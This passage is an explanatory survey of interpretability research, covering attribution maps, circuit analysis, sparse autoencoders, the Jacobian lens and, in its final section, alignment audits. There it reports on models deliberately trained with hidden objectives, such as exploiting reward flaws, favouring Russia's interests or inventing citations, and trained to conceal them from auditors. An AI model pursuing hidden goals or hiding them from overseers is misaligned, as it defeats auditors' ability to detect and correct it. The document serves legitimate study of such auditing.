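Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, trained a classifier to tell posts in a Christian newsgroup from posts in an atheist one, and it was right on 94% of held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those came from the atheist group. On a new set of web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. A version trained without many of the misleading words scored lower on the original test (88.6%) but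 higher on the web pages (69.0%).

People without training in machine learning could use the explanations too. Online workers who saw LIME's explanations for a few posts usually picked the better of the two classifiers, even though it had scored lower on the original test. In another experiment, three rounds of workers marked words for removal, with each round taking under four minutes, and the retrained classifiers did much better on the web pages.

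LIME's best-known demonstration is less persuasive. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf, but no husky, stood in snow. Before seeing explanations, 10 of 27 graduate students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The same students answered the same questions both times and there was no comparison group, so being asked again may account for some of the change.

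Medical models can also rely on misleading cues. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model by Deasy and colleagues that predicted deaths in intensive care partly from whether a priest had visited. The model might be accurate in one hospital and fail in another with different customs.

These successes are compatible with the impossibility theorems. The newsgroup scores only suggested a fault, and the test on new web pages confirmed it. But a developer who sees no suspicious cue on a map cannot safely conclude that the model relies on none.

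### Legal duties and language models

In 2022, Bilodeau and colleagues listed uses of SHAP and Integrated Gradients in intensive-care alerts, cancer diagnosis and chemistry. Researchers still treat the methods as standard. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), for example, names LIME, SHAP and the grey-square test as typical ways to help people evaluate a model's output. Such papers show that research continues, but they are weak evidence of how many hospitals or lenders rely on the scores.

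The law gives organisations another reason to produce explanations. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, refers to a person's right to an explanation of how an organisation has processed their data. Toner and Acharya note that lawyers dispute whether and how this applies to machine learning, but suggest that the prospect of a legal duty may have encouraged European research. SHAP is an obvious candidate for meeting such a duty because it can explain any decision with a short list of reasons, each with a score. But a rejected borrower probably wants to know what to change, and the theorems show that the list is not a reliable guide to that.

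For large language models, developers can score tokens instead of pixels, but each token of a reply is a separate prediction. A 500-token reply to a 1,000-token prompt would need 500 maps, the last with 1,499 scores. Exact Shapley values for the prompt alone would involve 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of tokens. Treating the prompt as ten paragraphs reduces this to 1,024 combinations, which is feasible and could show which paragraph an answer depended on. But removing a paragraph might not change the answer if the model had already learned the same fact in training.

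Language models can also write out reasons for their answers, and researchers are testing whether these help. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* gave 101 radiologists a bare diagnosis from GPT-4, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or a step-by-step rationale. Written rationales are easier to read than a map of token scores, but *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* warns that a wrong rationale may hide a model's errors if it is well written. A rationale also may not match the computation that produced the answer, and checking this requires methods that examine the network's internal steps.

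## Reverse-engineering computations inside networks

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out a network's internal steps, ideally in enough detail to write them as an algorithm. They look for circuits, which are sets of connected parts of a network that together carry out one identifiable computation, such as copying a name from earlier in a sentence. An attribution map can show that the name mattered, but a circuit should also show how the network used it.

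Most of this work concerns transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token and updates these lists layer by layer. Parts called attention heads copy information from one token's list to another's, and blocks of neurons process each list separately. The model then converts the last token's final list into a raw score for every possible next token.

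### Activation patching

The main causal test is activation patching, which puts activity from one run of a network into another run to see whether the output changes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as three runs. One example prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a language model should complete with "Mary".

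1. Run the model on this sentence and save the activity of every part.
2. Run it on a version that lacks the relevant information, for example one with three unrelated names in place of Mary, John and John.
3. Run the original sentence again, but replace the output of one head with its output from step 2. Let the rest of the computation continue as normal.

If the score for "Mary" drops, the answer depended on information from that head. Researchers can also do the reverse, inserting the head's original activity while the network processes the altered sentence. If this brings "Mary" back, that activity is enough to produce the answer.

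Researchers may replace a head's original activity with zeros, its average activity, or its activity on another input, and this choice can affect the result. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that using zeros and using activity from other inputs led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons.

### Addition on a circle

The best-known full success is in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), which reverse-engineered a small transformer trained to add two numbers modulo 113. In this arithmetic, counting starts again at 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons, and trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of these right but failed on the other pairs. It got nearly all of those right only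 after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

The team found that the network treats addition as rotation. Imagine the numbers from 0 to 112 spaced evenly around a circle. Turning by 100 steps and then by another 20 ends 7 steps past the starting point, which is the correct answer. The network represents each number *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and the whole number *k* sets how far each step turns. It then combines the two inputs *a* and *b* using standard trigonometric identities:

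cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

Finally, it scores every possible answer *c*:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

This score reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct answer. With a single value of *k*, some wrong answers would score almost as high. For example, with *k* = 14, an answer that is off by eight still scores 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores for five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the correct answer gets 5 and the one off by eight gets only about 1.4.

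Several kinds of evidence support this account. The activity of 433 of the 512 neurons closely followed a simple formula in sines and cosines of a single frequency. The output depended almost entirely on ten combinations of neurons, a cosine and a sine for each value of *k*, and the identities were visible in them. For *k* = 14, one combination was roughly

44.6 cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − 43.6 sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

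which is very nearly 44.1 cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)). That single cosine accounted for 93.2% of the variation in the combination.

The strongest evidence came from removing parts of the computation. Without the ten combinations, the loss rose from almost zero to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing evenly among 113 answers. When the team instead removed everything from the output except the five key frequencies, the loss fell by 70%, so the network was apparently doing nothing else that helped.

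Because they knew the algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could also follow its development. It formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data. Accuracy then jumped suddenly, as a penalty on large parameters removed the memorised answers.

Other networks have learned the same method. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the identities in an image generator trained to add numbers shown as pictures. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings led to different circuits for this task.

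### How GPT-2 small picks a name

A network that only adds numbers is much easier to study than one trained on general text. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examined GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model with 117 million parameters, on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The model gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 examples.

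The team worked backwards from the output, using a form of patching that isolates the direct influence of one part on another. They found a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and sorted these into seven groups. Three groups do most of the work:

- Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has appeared before.
- S-inhibition heads use this signal to steer the next group away from "John".
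- Name-mover heads copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output.

Another group of heads lowers the score of the right name, perhaps to limit the loss when the model is wrong. The most surprising group was the backup name movers, which took over when the team switched off all the ordinary name movers, so performance fell by only 5%.

To measure faithfulness, the team replaced the activity of every head outside the circuit with averages, then measured how far the raw score of the right name exceeded that of the wrong one. The difference averaged 3.56 for the full model, and a gap of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". The circuit alone reached 87% of this difference. A smaller circuit without the backup heads came even closer to the full model, so faithfulness is weak evidence that a circuit includes everything the model uses.

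Completeness is a harder test. It removes the same set of heads *K* from the circuit *C* and from the full model *M*, and compares their average score differences *F*:

| *F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*) |

If the circuit is complete, this number should be small for every choice of *K*. It was small when the team removed random heads or whole groups, but it rose as high as 3.09, or 87% of the full model's score, when they searched for the most damaging sets. As with adversarial attacks on image classifiers, a directed search found a failure that random tests had missed.

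The circuit helped the team predict a mistake. The model relies on detecting the repeated name, so repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. In such sentences, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. Wang and colleagues accept that someone could have found this trick without the circuit. They also did not explain what the blocks of neurons contribute, although the model could not do the task when they switched off every block after the first.

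### A model 600 times larger

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied the same tools to Chinchilla, the company's 70-billion-parameter model. They studied how it answers multiple-choice questions with options labelled A to D. To keep the problem manageable, they examined only how the model gets from the correct answer to its letter, not how it knows the answer.

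Thirty-two of Chinchilla's 5,120 attention heads, along with 13 blocks of neurons, accounted for 80% of the positive direct contributions to the correct letter. Patching these 45 parts together recovered most of the model's performance, so the method for locating important parts worked at this scale.

Explaining what those parts compute was harder. Some heads pick out the correct letter, and the team suspected that these heads represent a general idea such as "second item in the list". The team reduced the relevant activity to three dimensions, which was enough to explain the heads' behaviour on ordinary questions. When they replaced A to D with random letters such as O, E, B and P, this simplified version recovered only a third to a half of the loss. The explanation was partly right, but the heads also respond to something specific to the letters A to D.

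The two parts with the largest direct effects had much less influence once the rest of the network could adjust to a change in them, and Lieberum and colleagues had no satisfying explanation for this. They also had not found most of the earlier steps in the circuit.

### Labour and narrow tasks

Each of the three projects took a great deal of expert work to explain one narrow ability, and two of the papers call for automation. The tasks were also unusually easy to study. The GPT-2 sentences came from 15 templates, and the Chinchilla questions came from six subjects in which the model did particularly well. In each case, a person could state a correct algorithm before looking inside the network, which is much harder to do for an ability such as deceiving a user.

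An explanation that works on a few templates may also fail on other text. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) checked a head in another language model that earlier researchers had labelled a "previous-token head". On 150 examples of more varied text, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

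More than one circuit may pass every test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), using networks small enough to check exhaustively. They trained a network to output 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One algorithm for this is "A or B, but not both", and another is "A without B, or B without A". The two always give the same output but take different steps.

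The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. The team found 85 circuits inside it that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logical steps, for a total of more than 45,000 explanations. They then started from the two algorithms and looked for places in the network where either one fitted, using a test similar to activation patching. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one.

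As the team increased the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks. A language model has to use its parameters for a huge number of tasks, so it might have fewer possible explanations than a toy network of the same size. But nobody can list all the circuits in a large model to check.

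Evidence from real language models is mixed. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for continuing a repeated sequence from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They varied how common the sequence's tokens were in the training data. The circuits contained different connections, but they also worked on tokens of other frequencies. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The differences were therefore mostly in connections that the computation did not need.

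*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) had a less reassuring result, because the circuits it compared were not functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* found that alternative circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict or control a network, even if other explanations fit equally well. That standard is reasonable for a developer who wants to correct a known error. It is less helpful to someone who wants to rule out a hidden computation, because a circuit can reproduce a behaviour well while leaving out other parts of the network that can also produce it, as the backup heads in GPT-2 show.

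### Automating the search

Researchers usually answer the objection about labour by automating the work. A method called ACDC starts with the whole network and repeatedly removes the connections that have the least effect on the output when patched. Newer methods save computation by estimating these effects from gradients. Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC to find their 75 circuits, which would have been too many to trace by hand.

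They also found that a common test of such circuits can greatly overstate their accuracy. If ACDC selects one connection from a head, the test keeps all of that head's outgoing connections. This raised the measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with a test that kept only the selected connections.

ACDC finds the parts of a circuit but doesn't explain what they do. Haklay and colleagues built an AI agent with Claude Opus 4.1 to find these explanations. The agent proposes explanations for a part, tests them with patching and other tools, and revises them. In tests on six published circuits, it used its tools about 14 times per part. Its explanations often matched those of human experts, but not consistently. Simply giving Claude a fixed set of experimental results worked about as well.

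Even the matches are uncertain evidence of skill, because Claude showed signs of having memorised the published answer for at least one circuit. Some mismatches, however, came from errors or gaps in the human explanations.

### Networks with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead trained networks to be easier to understand. After each training step, they keep only the largest weights (the parameters that connect one part of the network to another) and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest networks, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections to trace.

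The team trained these networks on Python code and looked for the smallest circuits that could do 20 simple tasks. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks with the same overall loss. One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, while another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the text. The networks could still do the tasks when the team kept only such circuits, but did much worse when the team removed them. This makes a hidden backup less likely than in GPT-2.

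Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so the team expected a very long list to dilute the signal and cause mistakes. Very long lists did cause mistakes, both in the full sparse network and in ordinary networks of similar ability. A successful prediction about unfamiliar inputs is better evidence for an explanation than a high score on the inputs used to find it.

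Weight-sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary networks of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. The researchers still needed about a day to analyse each of the three circuits they studied closely, which they had chosen because they looked simple. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be understood one at a time, but that this is not true of ordinary networks.

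Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse networks to explain ordinary ones. They trained a sparse network alongside an existing ordinary model, with small converters that translate activity between the two. They then changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to use the other mark. A test on a second task had a weaker effect, and the results are preliminary. Other researchers work directly on existing models, building graphs from features learned from the models' own activity.

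## Sparse autoencoders and the search for readable features

To build a graph of a model's computation, researchers first need parts they can interpret. Single neurons would work if each responded to one thing, such as the colour red or a dog's snout, as in the ideal image classifier that *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes. Some neurons in real image classifiers do respond to one thing, but such neurons seem to be rare in language models, where many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

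### More directions than neurons

Elhage and colleagues explain this by superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. They assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the network's activity and that active features add together. The activity of two neurons can be drawn as a point on a graph, with one neuron on each axis, and each feature is an arrow from the centre. Only two arrows can be at right angles to each other, so only two features can be stored without affecting each other.

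Five arrows fit if they point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72° apart. Suppose only the first arrow's feature is active, at strength 1. To read a feature, the network measures how far the activity extends along that feature's arrow. This gives 1 for the first feature, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for each of the other two. The last four readings should be 0, and their errors are called interference. A non-linear step that sets every reading below 0.4 to 0 would remove them.

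Neurons are hard to read because a single neuron can respond to several features. In the same example, the neuron that gives the distance across responds to all five, with an activity of 1 for the first, 0.31 for two others and −0.81 for the remaining two.

Superposition works badly when many features are active together. If the first and third features are both active at strength 1, the readout is 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for the second, which is absent. A network therefore benefits from superposition only if its features are sparse, meaning each is absent most of the time. Elhage and colleagues confirmed this by training small networks to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the networks stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four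 as two pairs of opposite arrows. At 90%, they stored all five as a pentagon.

Large models have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of their result carries over from toy networks to real ones. They also struggled to define a feature, and preferred to call it a property to which any large enough network would reliably devote a neuron, a definition they admit is slightly circular. It gives no practical way to list the features of an existing model, so researchers have no correct list against which to check methods for finding them.

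### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite another network's activity as a sum of a few features drawn from a large dictionary. It has two steps, an encoder and a decoder:

*z* = σ(*x W*₁ + *b*₁)

*x̂* = *z W*₂ + *b*₂

Here *x* is the list of numbers describing the model's activity at one token. The encoder turns it into *z*, which has one number for each feature in the dictionary and usually far more entries than *x*. The function σ sets low values to zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's value by that feature's direction, which is a row of *W*₂, and adds the results to get *x̂*, a reconstruction of *x*. The *b* terms are constants learned in training.

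Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give a common version of the loss:

*L* = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

The first term is the sum of the squared errors in the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the features, multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher chooses. This term penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once.

Take an activity vector of (2.2, 1.6) and a dictionary of three features with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0.6, 0.8) and C = (0, −1). Leave out the constants, and let σ replace negative numbers with zero. Suppose the encoder has learned these weights:

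- A: 1 × 2.2 − 0.75 × 1.6 = 1
- B: 0 × 2.2 + 1.25 × 1.6 = 2
- C: 0 × 2.2 − 1 × 1.6 = −1.6, which becomes 0

The decoder then calculates 1 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, 1.6), which reconstructs the vector perfectly from two features. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. Values of 0.4, 3 and 0.8 would also reconstruct the vector perfectly, but they use all three features and give a loss of 0.42. The second term in the loss therefore pushes training toward the solution with fewer features.

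This penalty also makes the autoencoder learn feature values that are too small. Lowering the two values to 0.97 and 1.97, for example, makes the reconstruction slightly wrong but reduces the loss to about 0.297. Other versions avoid this by penalising the number of active features instead of their size, or by keeping only the *K* largest values and setting the rest to zero.

Training produces directions without names. To name a feature, researchers usually give a language model some texts in which the feature is strongly active and some in which it is not, and ask what the first group has in common. They can then test the feature's effect by steering, which means changing its value while the model runs. In the example, raising B from 2 to 5 changes the activity to (4, 4), and the rest of the model uses this new activity. If B stands for baseball, the model's output should now mention baseball.

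### From one layer to Claude and GPT-4

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a one-layer language model in 2023. They found features with simple meanings, such as Arabic text or citations in scientific papers. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, and researchers at OpenAI trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4. One of the features in Claude represented the Golden Gate Bridge. When Anthropic raised its value, the chatbot mentioned the bridge in most of its answers. An interpretability team at Google DeepMind made scaling the method to larger models one of its two main goals.

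A list of features does not explain how a model uses them. In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published attribution graphs, which show which features were active on a single prompt and how strongly each affected the others and the final answer. The features come from a transcoder, a variant of the autoencoder that uses the activity at one layer to predict the output of a later one. When Claude had to write the second line of a rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit" and for words ending in "it" were active before it began the line, so it had apparently chosen a rhyme in advance.

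Lindsey and colleagues said the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That is much more than circuits found by hand could cover, but even in the successful cases, the graphs show only part of the computation.

### Tests against simple baselines

Researchers had no known set of correct features to compare against, so they mostly judged autoencoders by how accurately they reconstructed activity with a given number of features. In 2025 several teams tested whether the features worked better than simpler methods on practical tasks.

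*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) used 500 concepts and two layers from each of two open-weight Google models, the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. The first task was to detect whether a text contained a concept. Some texts were traps that used a related word in a different sense. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a method rates a random text with the concept above a random one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

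The simplest alternative, difference in means, averages the model's activity over texts that contain the concept and subtracts the average over texts that don't. This gives a direction, and new texts are scored by how far the model's activity on them extends along it. A linear probe is similar but learns its direction by training on the labelled texts.

The second task was to steer the model into including the concept in its reply to an unrelated instruction. A language model gave each reply three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is 0 if any grade is 0.

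| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen by its name | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder, feature chosen using labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The last two rows suggest that much of the failure at detection came from badly named features. When the team used labelled texts to pick the best feature for each concept, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, about the same as the 0.914 scored by a method that only counted the words in each text. Picking better features did not improve steering. Prompting had an advantage there because developers train models to follow prompts. Difference in means has no such advantage, yet it also beat the autoencoder.

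Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a second negative result in March 2025. They trained detectors for harmful requests, including requests disguised by jailbreaks, on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. They expected autoencoders to do well under this distribution shift, because a detector that relies on a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

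Instead, the detectors built on autoencoder features did worse than a linear probe on the model's ordinary activity, which had an AUROC of 1.0 in training and 0.999 on the unfamiliar examples. A detector using one feature could not fit the training data. Detectors using about 20 features did well on familiar data but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar set. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The autoencoder's reconstruction of the activity was itself missing some of the necessary information. A linear probe trained on the reconstruction instead of the original activity had an AUROC 0.048 lower on unfamiliar examples, but only 0.002 lower on familiar ones.

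One possible explanation is that harmful intent is a mixture of many concepts, which a probe can combine but a few features cannot capture. Another is that the autoencoder failed to learn the right features. Smith and colleagues could not tell which was correct, but either would make the method less useful for a task developers care about. They cut back their basic research on autoencoders.

A broader comparison gave a similar result. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on 113 classification tasks, including some with few examples, rare positives or wrong labels. Autoencoders did worse on average than a simple probe under each of these conditions. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same team describes repeatedly seeing promising gains that disappeared once it found a strong baseline. Defences of image classifiers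 had similarly looked promising until someone tried a strong attack.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) later reported better results for steering with autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen named features by matching them to the tags people had put on posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. With these names, autoencoders on the larger Gemma model scored about as well on several subjects as AxBench had reported for LoRA, a form of further training that takes little compute. They were still worse than prompting.

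The comparison favors autoencoders, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags and took LoRA's score from the original benchmark, which used other concepts. Their simpler labels also improved prompting results, so they might have improved LoRA's too. Still, the paper strengthens the case that poor feature names were partly responsible for the weak results of 2025. It does not make steering by features attractive for products, and Jørgensen and Hansen call such steering a form of "controlled" damage to the model.

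### Finding what nobody thought to look for

Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but argue that they concern the wrong kind of task. Detecting dogs in a text, or making a model talk about a bridge, starts from a concept that someone has already specified. A linear probe is bound to do well on such tasks, because it is trained on labelled examples of the concept and the model's original activity contains at least as much information as an autoencoder's reconstruction of it. But a probe cannot answer an open question, such as which properties of a headline make people click on it. An autoencoder can supply thousands of candidate features, and researchers can then check which ones predict clicks. Peng and colleagues also count the graphs of Claude's poem as an answer to an open question, since nobody had specified rhymes as something to look for.

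The DeepMind team found that one of the autoencoder features best at separating harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. The team looked at its data and found that only the harmless examples contained questions. It corrected this flaw before training the final detectors, so the autoencoder contributed to the linear probe's excellent score.

Kantamneni and colleagues also found similar flaws in datasets without an autoencoder, by training an ordinary probe and reading the texts to which it responded most strongly. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2026 that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, so the list of candidates from any one autoencoder is incomplete. As with attribution maps, an unexpected feature can be a valuable clue, but finding nothing suspicious is weak evidence that there are no problems.

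### Understanding models or solving problems

These results sharpened a disagreement about what interpretability research should aim for. The field's most ambitious goal is to reverse-engineer whole models. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's interpretability team had turned away from this goal. The team now starts from a proxy task, an objective test on which success would suggest progress towards a particular safety goal. It tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting and linear probes, and develops new ones only if those fail.

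Autoencoders were the main example of what had gone wrong for the DeepMind team, which Neel Nanda leads. The team had spent much of 2024 on them, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that improving the reconstruction scores taught the team little, because nobody knew how small the error needed to be. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) contrasts this with work at Anthropic in which a single steering direction made a Claude model less aware that it was being tested. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

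Some researchers think the team gave up too much. One reply to its announcement argues that the most important discoveries seldom start from a planned use, and that Newton could not have predicted how mechanics would change the world. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, objects to judging interpretability methods and black-box methods by the same scores. It argues that looking inside a model takes more effort, and that if the two approaches compete this way, researchers will end up keeping the methods that raise scores, whether or not those methods help anyone understand the model.

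Others had doubted the programme from the start. One researcher, who had left interpretability out of the agenda *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* because of such doubts, replied that the outcome was "entirely foreseeable" and blamed the field for deferring too much to its leading figures.

As with circuits, how complete an explanation must be depends on its purpose. Smith and colleagues think an approximate picture might be enough to find the cause of a strange failure, or even to notice a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. If so, practical tests are a sensible guide. But ruling out a hidden aim would take a far more complete account than any current method gives. DeepMind's team leaves open the possibility that more time and investment could achieve the larger goal. The objection to the team's scoring is fair, but without such tests, explanations that only look convincing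 can mislead researchers, as some attribution maps did.

### Words a model could say

In a large Anthropic study from July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues looked for internal activity that a model could put into words, whether or not it does so. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, needs no dictionary of learned features and no step to name them, because every direction it uses already corresponds to a token in the model's vocabulary.

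The lens starts from the model's activity *h* at some middle layer. The team calculates how a small change in each number of *h* would alter the final layer, at the current token and at later ones. It averages the results over 1,000 ordinary prompts to get a table *J* for that layer. Averaging matters because it separates what the activity generally disposes the model to say from what it happens to do in one sentence. The readout is then

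softmax(*W* · norm(*J h*))

where *W* is the model's own final step, which turns activity into a score for every token. The norm function rescales the activity, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens are the words that the activity makes the model most disposed to say, now or later.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. The lens showed "nine" at some layers and "seven" at later ones, although neither word appeared in the output. In another test, the model had to think of a sport and name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the answer. When the team swapped the "Soccer" direction with the "Rugby" one, the model answered "Rugby".

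In a further experiment, the team split the model's representations of various concepts into two parts. One was a sum of 16 lens directions, which accounted for only 6–7% of the variation, and the other was the remainder. The team then repeated the exchange with each part, scaled to the same strength. The lens part brought the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. The lens is defined by its effect on words, so some advantage was expected, but the size of the difference is still informative. With the lens directions suppressed, the model could still write fluently but had trouble with more complex reasoning.

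Gurnee and colleagues compare these findings with global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious in people when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. Dehaene and Naccache, two of the theory's developers, wrote an invited commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences, and Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside explanation of the work, says the results don't settle the question.

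The lens is simple enough to suit DeepMind's preference for basic methods, but Gurnee and colleagues use it to make a general claim about how language models are organised, which is closer to the older ambition. It is also consistent with the 2022 picture of superposition, since there are more lens directions than dimensions and only about 25 are meaningfully active at once. But these directions never account for more than 10% of the variation in a layer's activity. The readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the model, and the basic version misses any concept that takes more than one token to write.

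The model can also use information that the lens does not show. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for that word, Claude correctly supplied an adjective, but the word "adjective" never appeared in the readout. It appeared only when they asked which part of speech would come next.

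## Interpretability in audits of models before release

Developers already use interpretability methods in alignment audits of models they are about to release, although no method fully explains what a model computes. These audits search systematically for unwanted tendencies, such as a hidden goal or a habit of flattering users. Auditors mostly use black-box testing, in which they give the model tasks and watch what it does. White-box testing also examines or alters the model's internal activity. The main argument for it is that a model might behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. To find out whether white-box testing catches problems that black-box testing misses, researchers need models whose flaws they already know.

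### A model with a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic gave a language model the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its reward, and trained it to conceal this. Four teams who did not know the objective then tried to find it, and three succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says that some of the successful teams made good use of interpretability tools (*The Urgency of Interpretability*, 2025).

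The game shows that the tools can help skilled auditors, but not that the auditors needed them. A person who has learned the answer cannot play again, and four teams are too few to compare results with and without a tool. Anthropic therefore had AI agents play the same game and reported the results in July 2025 in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*. An agent could talk to the model, search its training data and look at its features. A single agent won 13% of the time, often failing because it fixed on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the win rate to 42%.

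Interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to winning. In one case, the tools led an agent to suspect that a model recommended bottled water too often, and a follow-up test confirmed it. But Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, so the 42% may overstate how well they would do on other models. Outside auditors would rarely have access to a developer's training data.

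### Fifty-six planted flaws

Sheshadri and colleagues, nearly all of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, made a larger comparison possible. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one version subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another invents citations about AI safety.

The team planted each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations that showed it or fictional documents that described it. It then trained the models not to confess. The milder version of this training only rewarded evasive answers, while the stricter version also penalised confessions. The 14 behaviours therefore gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

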